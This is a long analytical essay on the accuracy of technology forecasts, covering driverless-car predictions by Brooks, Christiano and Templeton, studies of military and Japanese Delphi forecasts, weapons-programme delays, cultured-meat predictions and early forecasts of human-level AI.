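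Brooks's account of what he meant in 2018 is reasonable, but he has not kept to that meaning. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review, Brooks (2026) agreed to count "Waymo style services" towards his prediction about 50 cities, because the world had changed. This put the prediction at little risk, since Waymo would have had to go from about ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong. Applying the same relaxed rule to his 2032 prediction would make it his clearest miss. His strict rule also helps him in comparisons with executives. Of 20 predictions from company leaders that he has tracked since 2017, 18 had come due by the end of 2025, and he says that none had come true.

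The phrase "no earlier than" also makes Brooks's predictions harder to get wrong. Anyone who said in 2018 that none of these things would ever happen would have the same perfect score in the strict column. Only one of the twelve predictions, the closure of a city area by 2031, also has a latest date, and Brooks says it is in "grave danger".

One of his newer forecasts has already failed. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, was years away from any realistic deployment and might never arrive, but it was carrying passengers in Austin eight months later. His forecast for Waymo was much more accurate. He thought it had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten in 2026, and it slightly exceeded that.

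### Bets and a joke that came close

In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to thought this was too optimistic, so he soon had about a dozen similar bets, and he lost them. Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified at the deadline.

Christiano put the probability at 60% in April 2016, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. In 2023 he thought that 30–40% would have been a better reading of the evidence, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, the best of the three. That does not refute him, because the most confident forecast in the right direction always scores best on a single outcome.

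After losing, he made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years (early 2026), for driverless cars to be available in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He gave three and a half years for them to make more than half of the journeys in each city. When asked almost three years later, he counted eleven cities on Waymo's website, though he thought a few still had waiting lists. He expected the first of these milestones to be met slightly less than three years after the forecast, which would make his median less than half a year too early. He also said that progress since 2016 had been at about the 20th percentile of what he expected then, meaning that he had thought faster progress about 80% likely.

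At a 2013 conference in London, someone asked Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, when robotaxis would arrive in the city. He answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he explains that the exact day was a joke but that he took the year from his serious predictions at the time. He calls the forecast almost exactly right, because three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start.

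Waiting for regulatory approval does not count as carrying passengers. In February Chan (2026) rode through London in a car from the British start-up Wayve and reported that the government planned to start its robotaxi trials in the spring, with Waymo and Baidu also hoping to take part. Baidu was still only testing there in late 2026. But Templeton's forecast had a horizon of almost 13 years, so the 30% rule allows an error of nearly four years either way, and he will have a hit if a public service opens before 2030. That would be an excellent result for such a long forecast, although nobody would have brought up the video if the date had been badly wrong.

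### Where the optimism was

After losing his bets, Christiano disputed the common claim that experts had been wildly optimistic about driverless cars. Most technical people he knew had thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars had told him it seemed crazy. He attributed the impression of optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

His sample was small and consisted of people he happened to meet. Underwood's surveys are a better test, and they support him on taxis. The respondents' median forecasts were 2025 for the first car that could drive itself through a city and 2030 for full automation, so they would mostly have bet against driverless taxis in ten cities by 2023. The surveys contradict him on private cars, because most of the panel expected drivers to be able to stop paying attention on freeways by 2020. McKinsey's executives made nearly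 the same mistake seven years later, when they were forecasting only three or four years ahead.

Christiano is right that a valuation proves little. In August 2018 Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion, and a year later they cut this to $105 billion because driverless taxis were spreading more slowly than they had assumed. Someone who gave Waymo only a 10% chance of reaching $1 trillion could still have defended a price of $100 billion, ignoring the cost of waiting. According to Brooks, at the end of 2025 Waymo was considering a stock market listing at around $100 billion, with annual revenue of about $350 million.

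Business Insider's headline about ten million cars was misleading, but some of the worst optimism was in IHS's sales forecasts. Professional analysts produced these forecasts, and the people who paid for them had good reason to trust them. Suppliers used such numbers to plan factories.

### Skill or luck

Individuals made the closest forecasts about driverless taxis. Brooks said that ten cities would not have them before 2025, and Christiano's second forecast, with a median of early 2026, was right to within months. Templeton was probably close on one city. But Christiano was forecasting only two and a half years ahead, and Templeton had worked with Google's project, so having no product to sell may matter less to accuracy than it seems.

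The tournaments have more forecasters and more questions, so it is easier to tell skill from luck. Three people finished in the top ten in both. If all ten leaders of the first tournament had returned to compete with 90 other regular participants, luck alone would have put three or more of them back in the top ten about 6% of the time, or about 1% of the time with 190 others. Of the 143 people who entered both tournaments, 15 were among the 20 most accurate on at least one question each time, compared with the two or three expected if everyone had the same chance. Some of that difference may be due to people who answered more questions and so had more chances to do well on one. The best entrants probably had real skill at forecasting events a few months ahead, though most of the questions that showed it were about electric cars.

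The individual records are too short to support even that conclusion. Brooks's taxi predictions all depend on the progress of the same few companies, and the dozen people who beat Christiano were correct about the same single event. It usually takes about 16 independent yes-or-no questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from someone tossing a coin. None of these individuals has answered more than a handful of such questions about driverless cars.

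## Studies that score old technology forecasts in bulk

Judging whether long-range forecasters have skill takes more than a dozen related predictions, but several hundred from many forecasters might be enough. A few researchers have therefore collected old technology forecasts from books, journals and government reports and checked whether they came true. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser found only a handful of such studies covering horizons of ten years or more and noted that they share many of the same limitations. Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead were 76% accurate, which looks incompatible with Fye and colleagues' finding that only 14% of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead were successful.

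### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990–2000 that described the weapons of 2020, and kept five. One is a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, then a US Army intelligence officer. The others are a 1996 magazine article by Richard Newman, a 1996 think-tank report by Michael Vickers, papers by Robert Scales and others from an Army planning project called Army After Next, and a 2000 book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything purely for ships or aircraft, and statements too vague or too secret to check. After they merged duplicates, 81 statements remained, of which O'Hanlon had made 33, alone or with others.

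Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army with doctorates and 20–30 years of experience, judged the statements in the fields they knew. They gave 637 verdicts, about eight per statement. They applied the readiness test, which even a system in experimental use can pass. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing verdict rather than an average, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

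The mean score was 0.76. If half-true statements count as correct, 66 of the 81 (81%) were correct. The figure rises to 89% if a statement only has to name a field that has advanced and still attracts research money. That last measure is very forgiving, since a forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 would pass it. Only 59 statements (73%) scored more than one half, a stricter measure that can be calculated from the paper's counts but that its authors don't highlight.

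Accuracy varied a lot between categories.

| Category | Group | Statements | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at visible targets | Physical | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at targets out of sight | Physical | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Physical | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Informational | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensors | Informational | 14 | 0.95 |
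| Command and control | Informational | 16 | 0.81 |

The paper gives means of 0.87 for the informational group and 0.65 for the physical group. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti counted every statement with a score of at least 0.5 as a success. That gives 36 successes out of 38 informational statements and 30 out of 43 physical ones. If both groups had the same success rate, about 31 and 35 would be expected. They used a version of the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected values:

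χ² = (N − 1)(ad − bc)² / (product of the four row and column totals)

Here N is 81, a and b are the informational successes and failures (36 and 2), and c and d are the physical ones (30 and 13). The result is

80 × (36 × 13 − 2 × 30)² / (38 × 43 × 66 × 15) ≈ 8.23

If the groups had the same success rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a thousand. The paper's P value is 0.0044, and recalculating it from the counts gives 0.0041, a negligible difference. If half-true statements count as failures, the successes are 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the probability rises to about 3%.

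The test assumes that the 81 statements are independent, which they are not. Five of Newman's describe features of what is essentially one networked map of the battlefield, so they were likely to succeed or fail together. If the 81 statements held only as much information as half as many independent ones, the probability would be about 0.04 on the more generous count. Kott and Perconti also chose the two groups after seeing the category means, although an earlier study had found a similar split. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a probability of 0.0044 implies.

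The paper's division between physical and informational technologies is also hard to apply to autonomous vehicles, which need both good sensors and a working machine. The paper classes automatic target recognition as physical, under weapons, but classes an unmanned sensor that recognises targets as informational.

### Unmanned vehicles and target recognition

The paper gives individual judges' scores for three example statements, two of which concern unmanned ground vehicles. Of the eight judges who scored the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave it 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0, for an average of 0.84. Of the nine who scored the statement that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, seven gave it 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0.3, for an average of 0.89.

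These scores are high for a technology that the US Army had failed to field by its 2015 target date, mostly because the test for operational use is easy to meet. Russia tried out the Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank, in Syria in 2018, and Russian researchers reported that its operators repeatedly lost contact with it. A trial like that counts as operational use, even if no army would want to rely on the vehicle.

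Kott and Perconti set out to score engineers' progress, but a planner in the 1990s needed to know what armies would have. The next table applies a harder test to twelve of the statements on unmanned vehicles and recognition. It shows whether at least one country had a few hundred of the described systems in regular service by the end of 2020.

| Statement | Forecaster | In service in numbers by the end of 2020? |
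|---|---|---|
| A tank, gun or mortar operates unmanned | O'Hanlon | No |
| A robotic ground vehicle serves as a scout | Peters, O'Hanlon | Partly: small robots that look into buildings and caves |
| Drones serve as scouts | Peters | Yes |
| Drones deliver weapons and jam radios | Vickers, O'Hanlon | Yes |
| Drones stay at high altitude for days | Newman | No |
| Swarms of armed drones destroy many ground targets | Scales, O'Hanlon, Vickers | No |
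| Front-line troops carry palm-sized drones | Newman | Yes |
| Sub-munitions home on a tank or other target by themselves | O'Hanlon | Yes |
| Loitering sub-munitions do the same | Newman | Partly: against radars, not tanks |
| A gun finds its target and fires automatically | Peters | Partly: against incoming missiles and shells |
| A system uses automatic target recognition | Newman | Yes |
| An unmanned sensor recognises targets on board | O'Hanlon | Partly: broad classes only |

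If "partly" earns half a mark, the twelve statements score 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Under the original test, all but the one about swarms would probably pass. The score for the unmanned tank falls from 0.84 to 0 and the score for the robotic scout from 0.89 to 0.5, while the scores for the simpler statements about drones don't change. The Pentagon's own record shows the same division, as drones spread quickly and unmanned fighting vehicles did not. Several of the verdicts are debatable, and a stricter scorer might also mark down the statement about target recognition, because it sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It came true as soon as any weapon used such software, even if the software worked badly in the field.

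### What might have distorted the score

Removing the caveats could have raised or lowered the score. O'Hanlon discussed his uncertainties at length, but the judges saw only a plain statement that a technology would exist. A forecaster who had called a weapon just about possible was scored as fully right if it appeared and fully wrong if it did not. The 0.76 therefore applies to the edited statements and can't show whether the forecasters were too confident or too cautious.

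The paper came out in 2018, two years before most of the forecasts fell due, and some of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025. Early scoring counts against forecasts of systems that arrive just before the deadline, and it favors forecasts that something would not arrive. O'Hanlon predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft. In October 2019 the US Air Force received a laser for shooting down drones, mounted on a small off-road vehicle, for a field trial. Under the paper's rules, that probably made his forecast false, however the judges had scored it earlier. A few such changes would barely move the average.

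A bigger concern is that the ten scientists who judged the forecasts led research for the same army whose officers had written some of them. Many of the scientists had presumably spent their careers on the technologies in question. Their knowledge of prototypes that outsiders have never heard of is useful, but they may also be quick to count a prototype as a success. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts in Army research and used the results to argue for more long-range forecasting. The scores may still be right, but a second panel of soldiers or auditors would have made them more convincing.

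Kott and Perconti themselves consider it a far more serious omission that they did not count what forecasters missed. Suppose that 62 of the 81 forecast systems appeared, but so did 62 other important ones that nobody had predicted. About three-quarters of the forecasts would have been correct, but they would have covered only half of the important systems that appeared.

The 81 statements missed both armed hobby drones and software that learns to recognise objects from labelled examples. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters, and armies had to improvise defences. The list also includes a forecast that was clearly too pessimistic. O'Hanlon expected that networks would lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield, but within a few years of his book American soldiers were watching live drone video on laptops.

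The study also has no baseline, and some of the statements were very easy. Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts, but Israel had already used them that way in Lebanon in 1982. O'Hanlon predicted in 2000 that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, as JSTARS had done in the 1991 Gulf War. Only five of the 81 statements are predictions that something will fail to appear or improve, and all five are O'Hanlon's. Nearly all the rest are predictions that a proposed technology will exist. Someone who predicted that every technology seriously proposed in the defence press of the 1990s would exist might have scored about as well. To test this, a researcher would have to list the proposals that these five sources rejected or ignored.

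One of the older studies that Kott and Perconti use for comparison avoids this problem. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care. Forecasters expected nine of them to happen within 30 years and the other nine not to. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is some evidence of skill, though in a field very different from robotics.

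### The case for trusting the forecasts

Kott and Perconti suggest that informational technologies may have been easier to forecast because technologies differ in nature and maturity, but they don't claim to know. In a later essay, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott argued more broadly that military technology develops along regular curves. He compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by the kinetic energy they could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of their own weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. In his view, new inventions kept the trend going, because each took over as an older technology levelled off.

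If the trend continues, the measure will grow about two and a half times in 20 years. That could help someone plan armour, but not predict whether the tank will have a crew. The Pentagon's drone planners had the same problem with processor speed.

Kott also writes that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, its cancelled family of networked vehicles, was decades away. That is hard to reconcile with the study's own results. Future Combat Systems relied on robotic scouts, unmanned guns and networked sensors, kinds of technology that his judges considered mostly or entirely available by 2020. The five sources would have encouraged a planner who read them in 1999, and trusted them three-quarters of the time, to start the programme. The forecasts could be right about each component and still be a poor guide to whether the Army could turn the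 components into an affordable force.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a short paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated that accuracy was "respectably high", at 76% or better depending on the definition. They recommended long-term forecasts as a guide for NATO's research decisions. The two looser measures in the 2018 paper do give at least 76%, but the stricter one gives 73%, and accuracy is lower still under a test that requires systems to be in service.

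### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The informational advantage also appears in a much older set of forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade the list. A forecast passed if the experts, on average, thought it was at least a good prediction of something that had materialised, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

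About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best-rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The experts disagreed most about loosely worded forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached 50%. Albright attributes this to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing and communication were becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, and each fall in cost let more people experiment and find new uses, which kept the trend going. This explanation is plausible for computers but less helpful for machine recognition, because DARPA's planners knew about the same trends in 1983 and still expected machine vision to arrive decades before it did.

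Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as badly overconfident too. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They described the 25 "less likely" possibilities on a second list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the 100 on the first list more than 83%. If they gave each 90% and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous, since Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

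### Hits within a window of dates

Albright, like Kott and Perconti, checked whether a predicted technology existed by a certain year. Engineers at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology, instead checked whether it arrived near the year the forecaster named. They first did this work for the Pentagon, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods.

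Using the 30% window, Fye and colleagues found that about 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were hits, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate on timing, while those based on expert opinion were best at predicting events that eventually happened, though often not at the predicted time.

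The 2013 study also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though its data could not explain why. It would be a mistake to apply this finding to driverless cars. The study could only score forecasts that were already due, so it includes none of the dates that carmakers began giving in 2012, which were for 2017 or later.

Mullins extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, up from 310 in the first project. Forecasts with short horizons and those based on numerical trends were again more accurate, as were forecasts about computing, autonomous systems and robotics. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random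 guess.

Mullins's 2018 study for Open Philanthropy checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It covered only forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, on population, economics and energy as well as technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 were hits, or 37%, compared with 18% for the economy and 41% for population. Kahn and Wiener's book got 12 hits out of 32, or 37.5%. That is close to Albright's 45%, although Mullins used a different rule and included the book's forecasts about population and national income.

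The 2018 study gives no separate hit rate for robotics. Mullins excluded 12 extreme errors from her statistical tests, including one robotics forecast. The forecaster predicted in 1975 that an event would happen by 1995, but her researchers concluded that it had already happened in 1961, perhaps because General Motors installed the first industrial robot that year. The researchers may have misread the forecast, since a forecaster is unlikely to predict something that happened 14 years earlier.

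Mullins's results don't support her conclusion that every forecasting method did better than random guessing. Expert opinion scored 17% in her statistical sample, below the 21% she gives for a random guess. Her test could not rule out that experts were at least as good as guessing, and she treated this as evidence that they were better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's 1964 Delphi study, so the low score may reflect that document more than expert forecasting in general.

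The second conclusion is that the forecast horizon made no difference to accuracy, which contradicts the 2013 study, in which accuracy fell steeply at longer horizons. However, the 30% rule gives longer-range forecasts a wider window in which to count as correct, and her appendix shows how much this helps a random guess.

| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Chance of a hit by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
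| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

Ten-year forecasts were hits almost three times as often as guesses. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were hardly better than guesses, if at all. Relative to guessing, accuracy fell with forecast distance, and the constant hit rate resulted from the scoring rule. The guesses are based on the crude assumption that an event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year period, but better guesses would probably also hit more often as the window widened.

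Both teams report that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. In the 2018 study, the events that happened arrived on average about a year before the forecast date. Expert forecasts were the most pessimistic, by about six years. But an error in years can be calculated only when the event has a date, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample had one. Most of the other 187 named something that had not happened by the time of the study, which for a technology means the forecast was too optimistic by an unknown amount. The average excludes all 187. Mullins also removed 12 extreme errors, but nine of those were pessimistic, for events that came at least 27 years before the forecast date. The finding of no bias therefore applies to forecasts that came true and is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

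### How 76% and 14% can both be right

Suppose someone in 1996 forecast 100 military systems for 2020, and that 62 appear by 2011, 14 more appear between 2013 and 2020, and the other 24 have still not appeared by 2028. The forecasts are 76% accurate under the readiness test, because 76 systems exist by 2020. They are only 14% accurate under the window rule, because the 30% window on a 24-year horizon runs from late 2012 to early 2027, and only 14 systems appear in that period. The two published figures therefore don't have to conflict, since the readiness test measures whether a system has arrived by the forecast date and the window rule measures how close to that date it arrived.

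In 1996 Vickers expected drones to deliver weapons by 2020, and a Predator fired missiles in Afghanistan in October 2001. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as entirely true. Under the window rule, it was too pessimistic and missed by about 11 years. If Vickers only meant that armies would have such drones in 2020, he was right. But Mullins always reads "by" as naming the year itself, which is harsh on forecasters who were describing a future army rather than predicting when a technology would arrive.

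Her own data show how large the effect can be. In the 2018 statistical sample, 56% of the forecast events happened at some point, but only 36% happened inside the window. For expert opinion, the figures were 33% and 17%. The 33% also casts doubt on the earlier claim that experts are especially good at predicting *whether* something will happen. Expert forecasts did worse on this measure than those based on trends, models or scenarios, though again mostly because of the RAND study.

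Other differences between the studies could explain the remaining gap between 56% and 76%. Kott and Perconti accepted experimental use and gave partial credit. They also turned conditional statements into firm ones, while Mullins excluded forecasts that said only that something "may" or "could" happen. Her sources went back to 1964 and included forecasts about national economies, which are very hard to predict, whereas theirs were recent and mostly written by defence specialists. The horizons also barely overlap. Kott and Perconti's 76% describes forecasts made 20 to 29 years ahead. The 2013 study's 14% describes forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead because, as Kott and Perconti note, that study removed longer horizons as outliers.

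The 76% is somewhat encouraging for someone deciding which technologies to research, since a prototype is often enough to justify that research. The 14% and the 37% matter more to a carmaker choosing what year to open a factory.

### What O'Hanlon thought he had missed

O'Hanlon supplied more of the 81 statements than anyone else, and he later graded his own forecasts. Brookings' *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* repeats a list from his 2000 book, which sorted 29 kinds of military technology by how fast he expected them to change over the next 20 years. He expected revolutionary change only in computer hardware and software, high change in eight areas including robotics, and modest or moderate change in the other 19, including ground combat vehicles, aircraft and ships.

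In Brookings' *Forecasting change in military technology, 2020-2040* (2018), he wrote that he thought he had been right about computers but should have put robotics in the top group. The hunt for al-Qaeda and the demand for expendable aircraft had moved drones to the forefront of warfare. He also wrote that he had not adequately anticipated how vulnerable better computers would make armies to cyberattack, and that this might be the most important development of the whole period.

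He was too pessimistic about robotics, and the 76% does not reflect this. He predicted that drones would carry weapons and laser designators, and they did, so those statements count as successes even though drones became far more important than he expected. The size of his error can't be measured, because "high" and "revolutionary" have no numbers attached and he graded his own work. His pessimism also applied mainly to aircraft, since he forecast an unmanned tank too and expected too much of it.

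## Whether the errors lean towards optimism

O'Hanlon expected too little of drones and too much of unmanned tanks, but both errors count simply as misses in a hit rate. Suppose that 100 forecasts produce 20 hits, 40 events that came earlier than forecast and 40 that came later. These forecasts were inaccurate, but they did not lean towards optimism or pessimism. If five events had come early and 75 late, the hit rate would still be 20%, but the forecasts would clearly lean towards optimism.

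Of the dates the companies gave for driverless cars, 14 have passed, and all 14 were too optimistic. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction and the dates were independent, the chance of this would be about one in 16,000. But the dates were not independent. If they held only as much information as four independent dates, the chance would be one in 16.

### Forecasts that are still open

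The direction of an error is hardest to measure when the event has still not happened. Take an invented set of ten forecasts whose dates have all passed. Six came true, two years late on average, and the other four are at least eight years overdue. A scorer who leaves out the four will report a mean delay of two years. Counting them at eight years each gives

(6 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 4.4 years

and this is only a minimum. It grows by 0.4 for every further year in which none of the four events happens.

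The median is a better measure because it can include forecasts whose events have not happened. If the six delays were 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years, the median of all ten would be 4 years, even if the last four events never happened. Without those four, it would be 1.5 years. This works only while fewer than half of the forecasts are open. Mullins's average error has the same flaw as the two-year mean, because it leaves out the open forecasts.

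Scoring forecasts only after their dates have passed can also hide pessimism. If an engineer forecasts an event for 2040 and it happens in 2026, the forecast is 14 years too pessimistic, but the audit will not include it until 2040. An audit held soon after the forecasts were made also includes only those from the most optimistic forecasters, because only the earliest dates have passed.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

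The Japanese government has polled experts about every five years since 1971 on what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. In these Delphi surveys, the median answer for each topic becomes its forecast. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a check of the first five surveys, in which panels of experts judged about 70% of the topics at least partly realised. The panels often could not say exactly when a topic had been realised, so they did not compare expected years with actual ones, and the 70% figure does not show whether the forecasts leaned towards optimism.

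*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives a better clue because it shows the status of each survey's topics about 20 years later.

| Survey | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
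| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Whether the forecasts look too optimistic depends almost entirely on whether partly realised topics count. According to Yokoo, the forecast dates were normally 15 to 20 years ahead, so well over half of the topics should have been realised by the time of these checks if the dates were unbiased. If only full realisation counts, the experts were much too optimistic in every survey. If partial realisation is enough, 64–84% of the topics passed, which is about what unbiased dates would produce.

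Full realisation fell from 28% to 10%, but the mix of topics also changed, so the fall does not show that the experts became worse at forecasting. About 24% of the topics in the first survey were short-term, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely a technology would spread, which judges tend to call partly realised. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a newer check by 未来工学研究所, covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys. It again found about 70% at least partly realised, even though 147 of the topics were included because they had failed an earlier check.

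The surveys also contain many pessimistic errors. Judges who looked back after 20 years found that 20–30% of the topics forecast for dates after their check had already come true, at least in part. Early arrivals were most common in the life sciences. The 1992 survey had 46 such topics in that field, and 29 had come true by the end of 2009, compared with only one or two each in energy and space. But the judges could be generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from 1992 that arrived more than five years early, all of them only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes, forecast for 2017.

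Livestock cloning is a clearer case. In the sixth survey, experts forecast that cloning from an adult animal's body cells would arrive in 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so the forecast was 18 years too pessimistic. Experts in 1971 had come closer. They forecast that laboratory animals would be cloned this way in 2000, and researchers cloned mice in 1998.

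Transport forecasts leaned towards optimism. In 1971 the experts expected a comprehensive traffic control system for large cities by 1983. The next four surveys gave 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003 for similar systems, and the judges accepted only the version in the 1982 survey as even partly realised. One of the topics closest to machine recognition was programming a computer by voice, which experts in 1977 forecast for 1996. The judges counted it as unrealised because few people wanted it. Programmers can now dictate instructions to AI coding tools, so it would probably count as realised today, more than 25 years late.

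Respondents' first answers may also be more optimistic than their second ones. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that when respondents were asked again, the forecast dates for about 20% of the topics moved later by two or three years. This is only weak evidence of optimism, since nobody has shown that the later dates were more accurate.

Checking which topics were realised cannot reveal an advance that the surveys never listed. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the surveys for topics that name AI. They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then fewer each time until there were none in 2010, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. By 2025 there were 44. A keyword search misses topics that describe recognition or translation without calling it AI, so the experts of 2010 may not have ignored the whole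 field. Still, scoring their survey would turn up no failed forecast that names AI, even though they did not foresee its rise.

### Delays in US weapons programmes

Delivery dates for weapons are official plans, so they mix forecasts with targets. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, 75 of which are formally major acquisition programmes. Of those 75, 43 had reached initial operational capability, which is when some units have the system and can use it. They had taken 132 months on average. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were scheduled to take 149 months. The other 15 had no date or a classified one.

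These figures measure how long programmes take, not how late they are. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is wrong because 12 years is roughly the average time from start to delivery. Real delays are shorter. The Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone, for example, is 2.5 years behind its plan for initial capability, and changes after testing could add to the delay.

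Two of the programmes that GAO examined closely have officially postponed initial capability by around a year or more since the previous assessment, compared with six the year before. But GAO expects further delays, because eight others have postponed the tests and production decisions that have to come first, leaving less time before delivery.

The 12-year average is also a real example of the problem with open forecasts. It leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them because of extensive delays. Three more programmes, including the Constellation frigate, had been cancelled, cut back or recommended for cancellation after five to 13 or more years of development. If future averages exclude them, the remaining programmes will look faster. One Navy project for a hypersonic anti-ship missile ended its rapid-development phase earlier than planned without delivering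 anything usable, so a scorer who checked only the end date would count the forecast as too pessimistic.

GAO's evidence that forecasts lean towards optimism is strong because its auditors review the most expensive programmes every year, whether or not they make the news. But this evidence applies only to programmes of that kind. With small drones, the Pentagon bought far more in the 2000s than it had planned.

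### Cultured meat

In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions about cultured meat (animal tissue grown from cells in a tank), most of them from the companies trying to sell it. In 2021, 84 had fallen due, and nine were correct. Dullaghan's January 2022 update covers only predictions that the meat would be on the market. Of the 90 that had fallen due, 10 were correct and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

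That unanimous direction is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because a prediction that meat will be on sale by 2020 also succeeds if the meat arrives in 2015, so it can fail only by being too optimistic. The failure rate is more useful. If each company had named a year it thought it had an even chance of meeting, about half of the predictions should have failed, but 89% did.

The 90 predictions were far from independent, because each year without a product in the shops made many of them fail together. They also had the earliest dates in the collection. When Dullaghan first counted, 189 of the 273 predictions were not yet due, and those may prove more accurate. Some errors were small. The American firm Just promised its first product for the end of 2018, then for 2019, and began selling cultured chicken in Singapore in December 2020.

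Predictions about price look worse. Dullaghan found 28 predictions that cultured meat would become as cheap as ordinary meat. The three whose dates had already passed had all failed, and most of the others were for years from 2024 to 2031. Cultured meat is still much more expensive, so the predictions for 2024 and 2025 have also failed.

Outsiders may have overcorrected for optimism. In 2021–2022 the research group Rethink Priorities, where Dullaghan worked, commissioned a panel of forecasters and experts, who gave cultured meat a low chance of reaching significant production volumes. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, a later evaluation of that work, suggests that the work may have reduced support and funding for the technology. The evaluation's organisers had heard of promising developments since the forecast, though from sources with possible conflicts of interest. The forecast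 has not yet been shown to be too pessimistic, but if it discouraged funders, it may have made low production more likely.

### Predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If people in every decade say "about 20 years", only the older predictions will have failed, because the newer ones are not yet due. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and that prediction had failed by 1985. A similar prediction made in 2012 cannot be shown wrong until 2032.

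Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later traced this result to a misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet. The error does not affect the clustering of the predicted dates.

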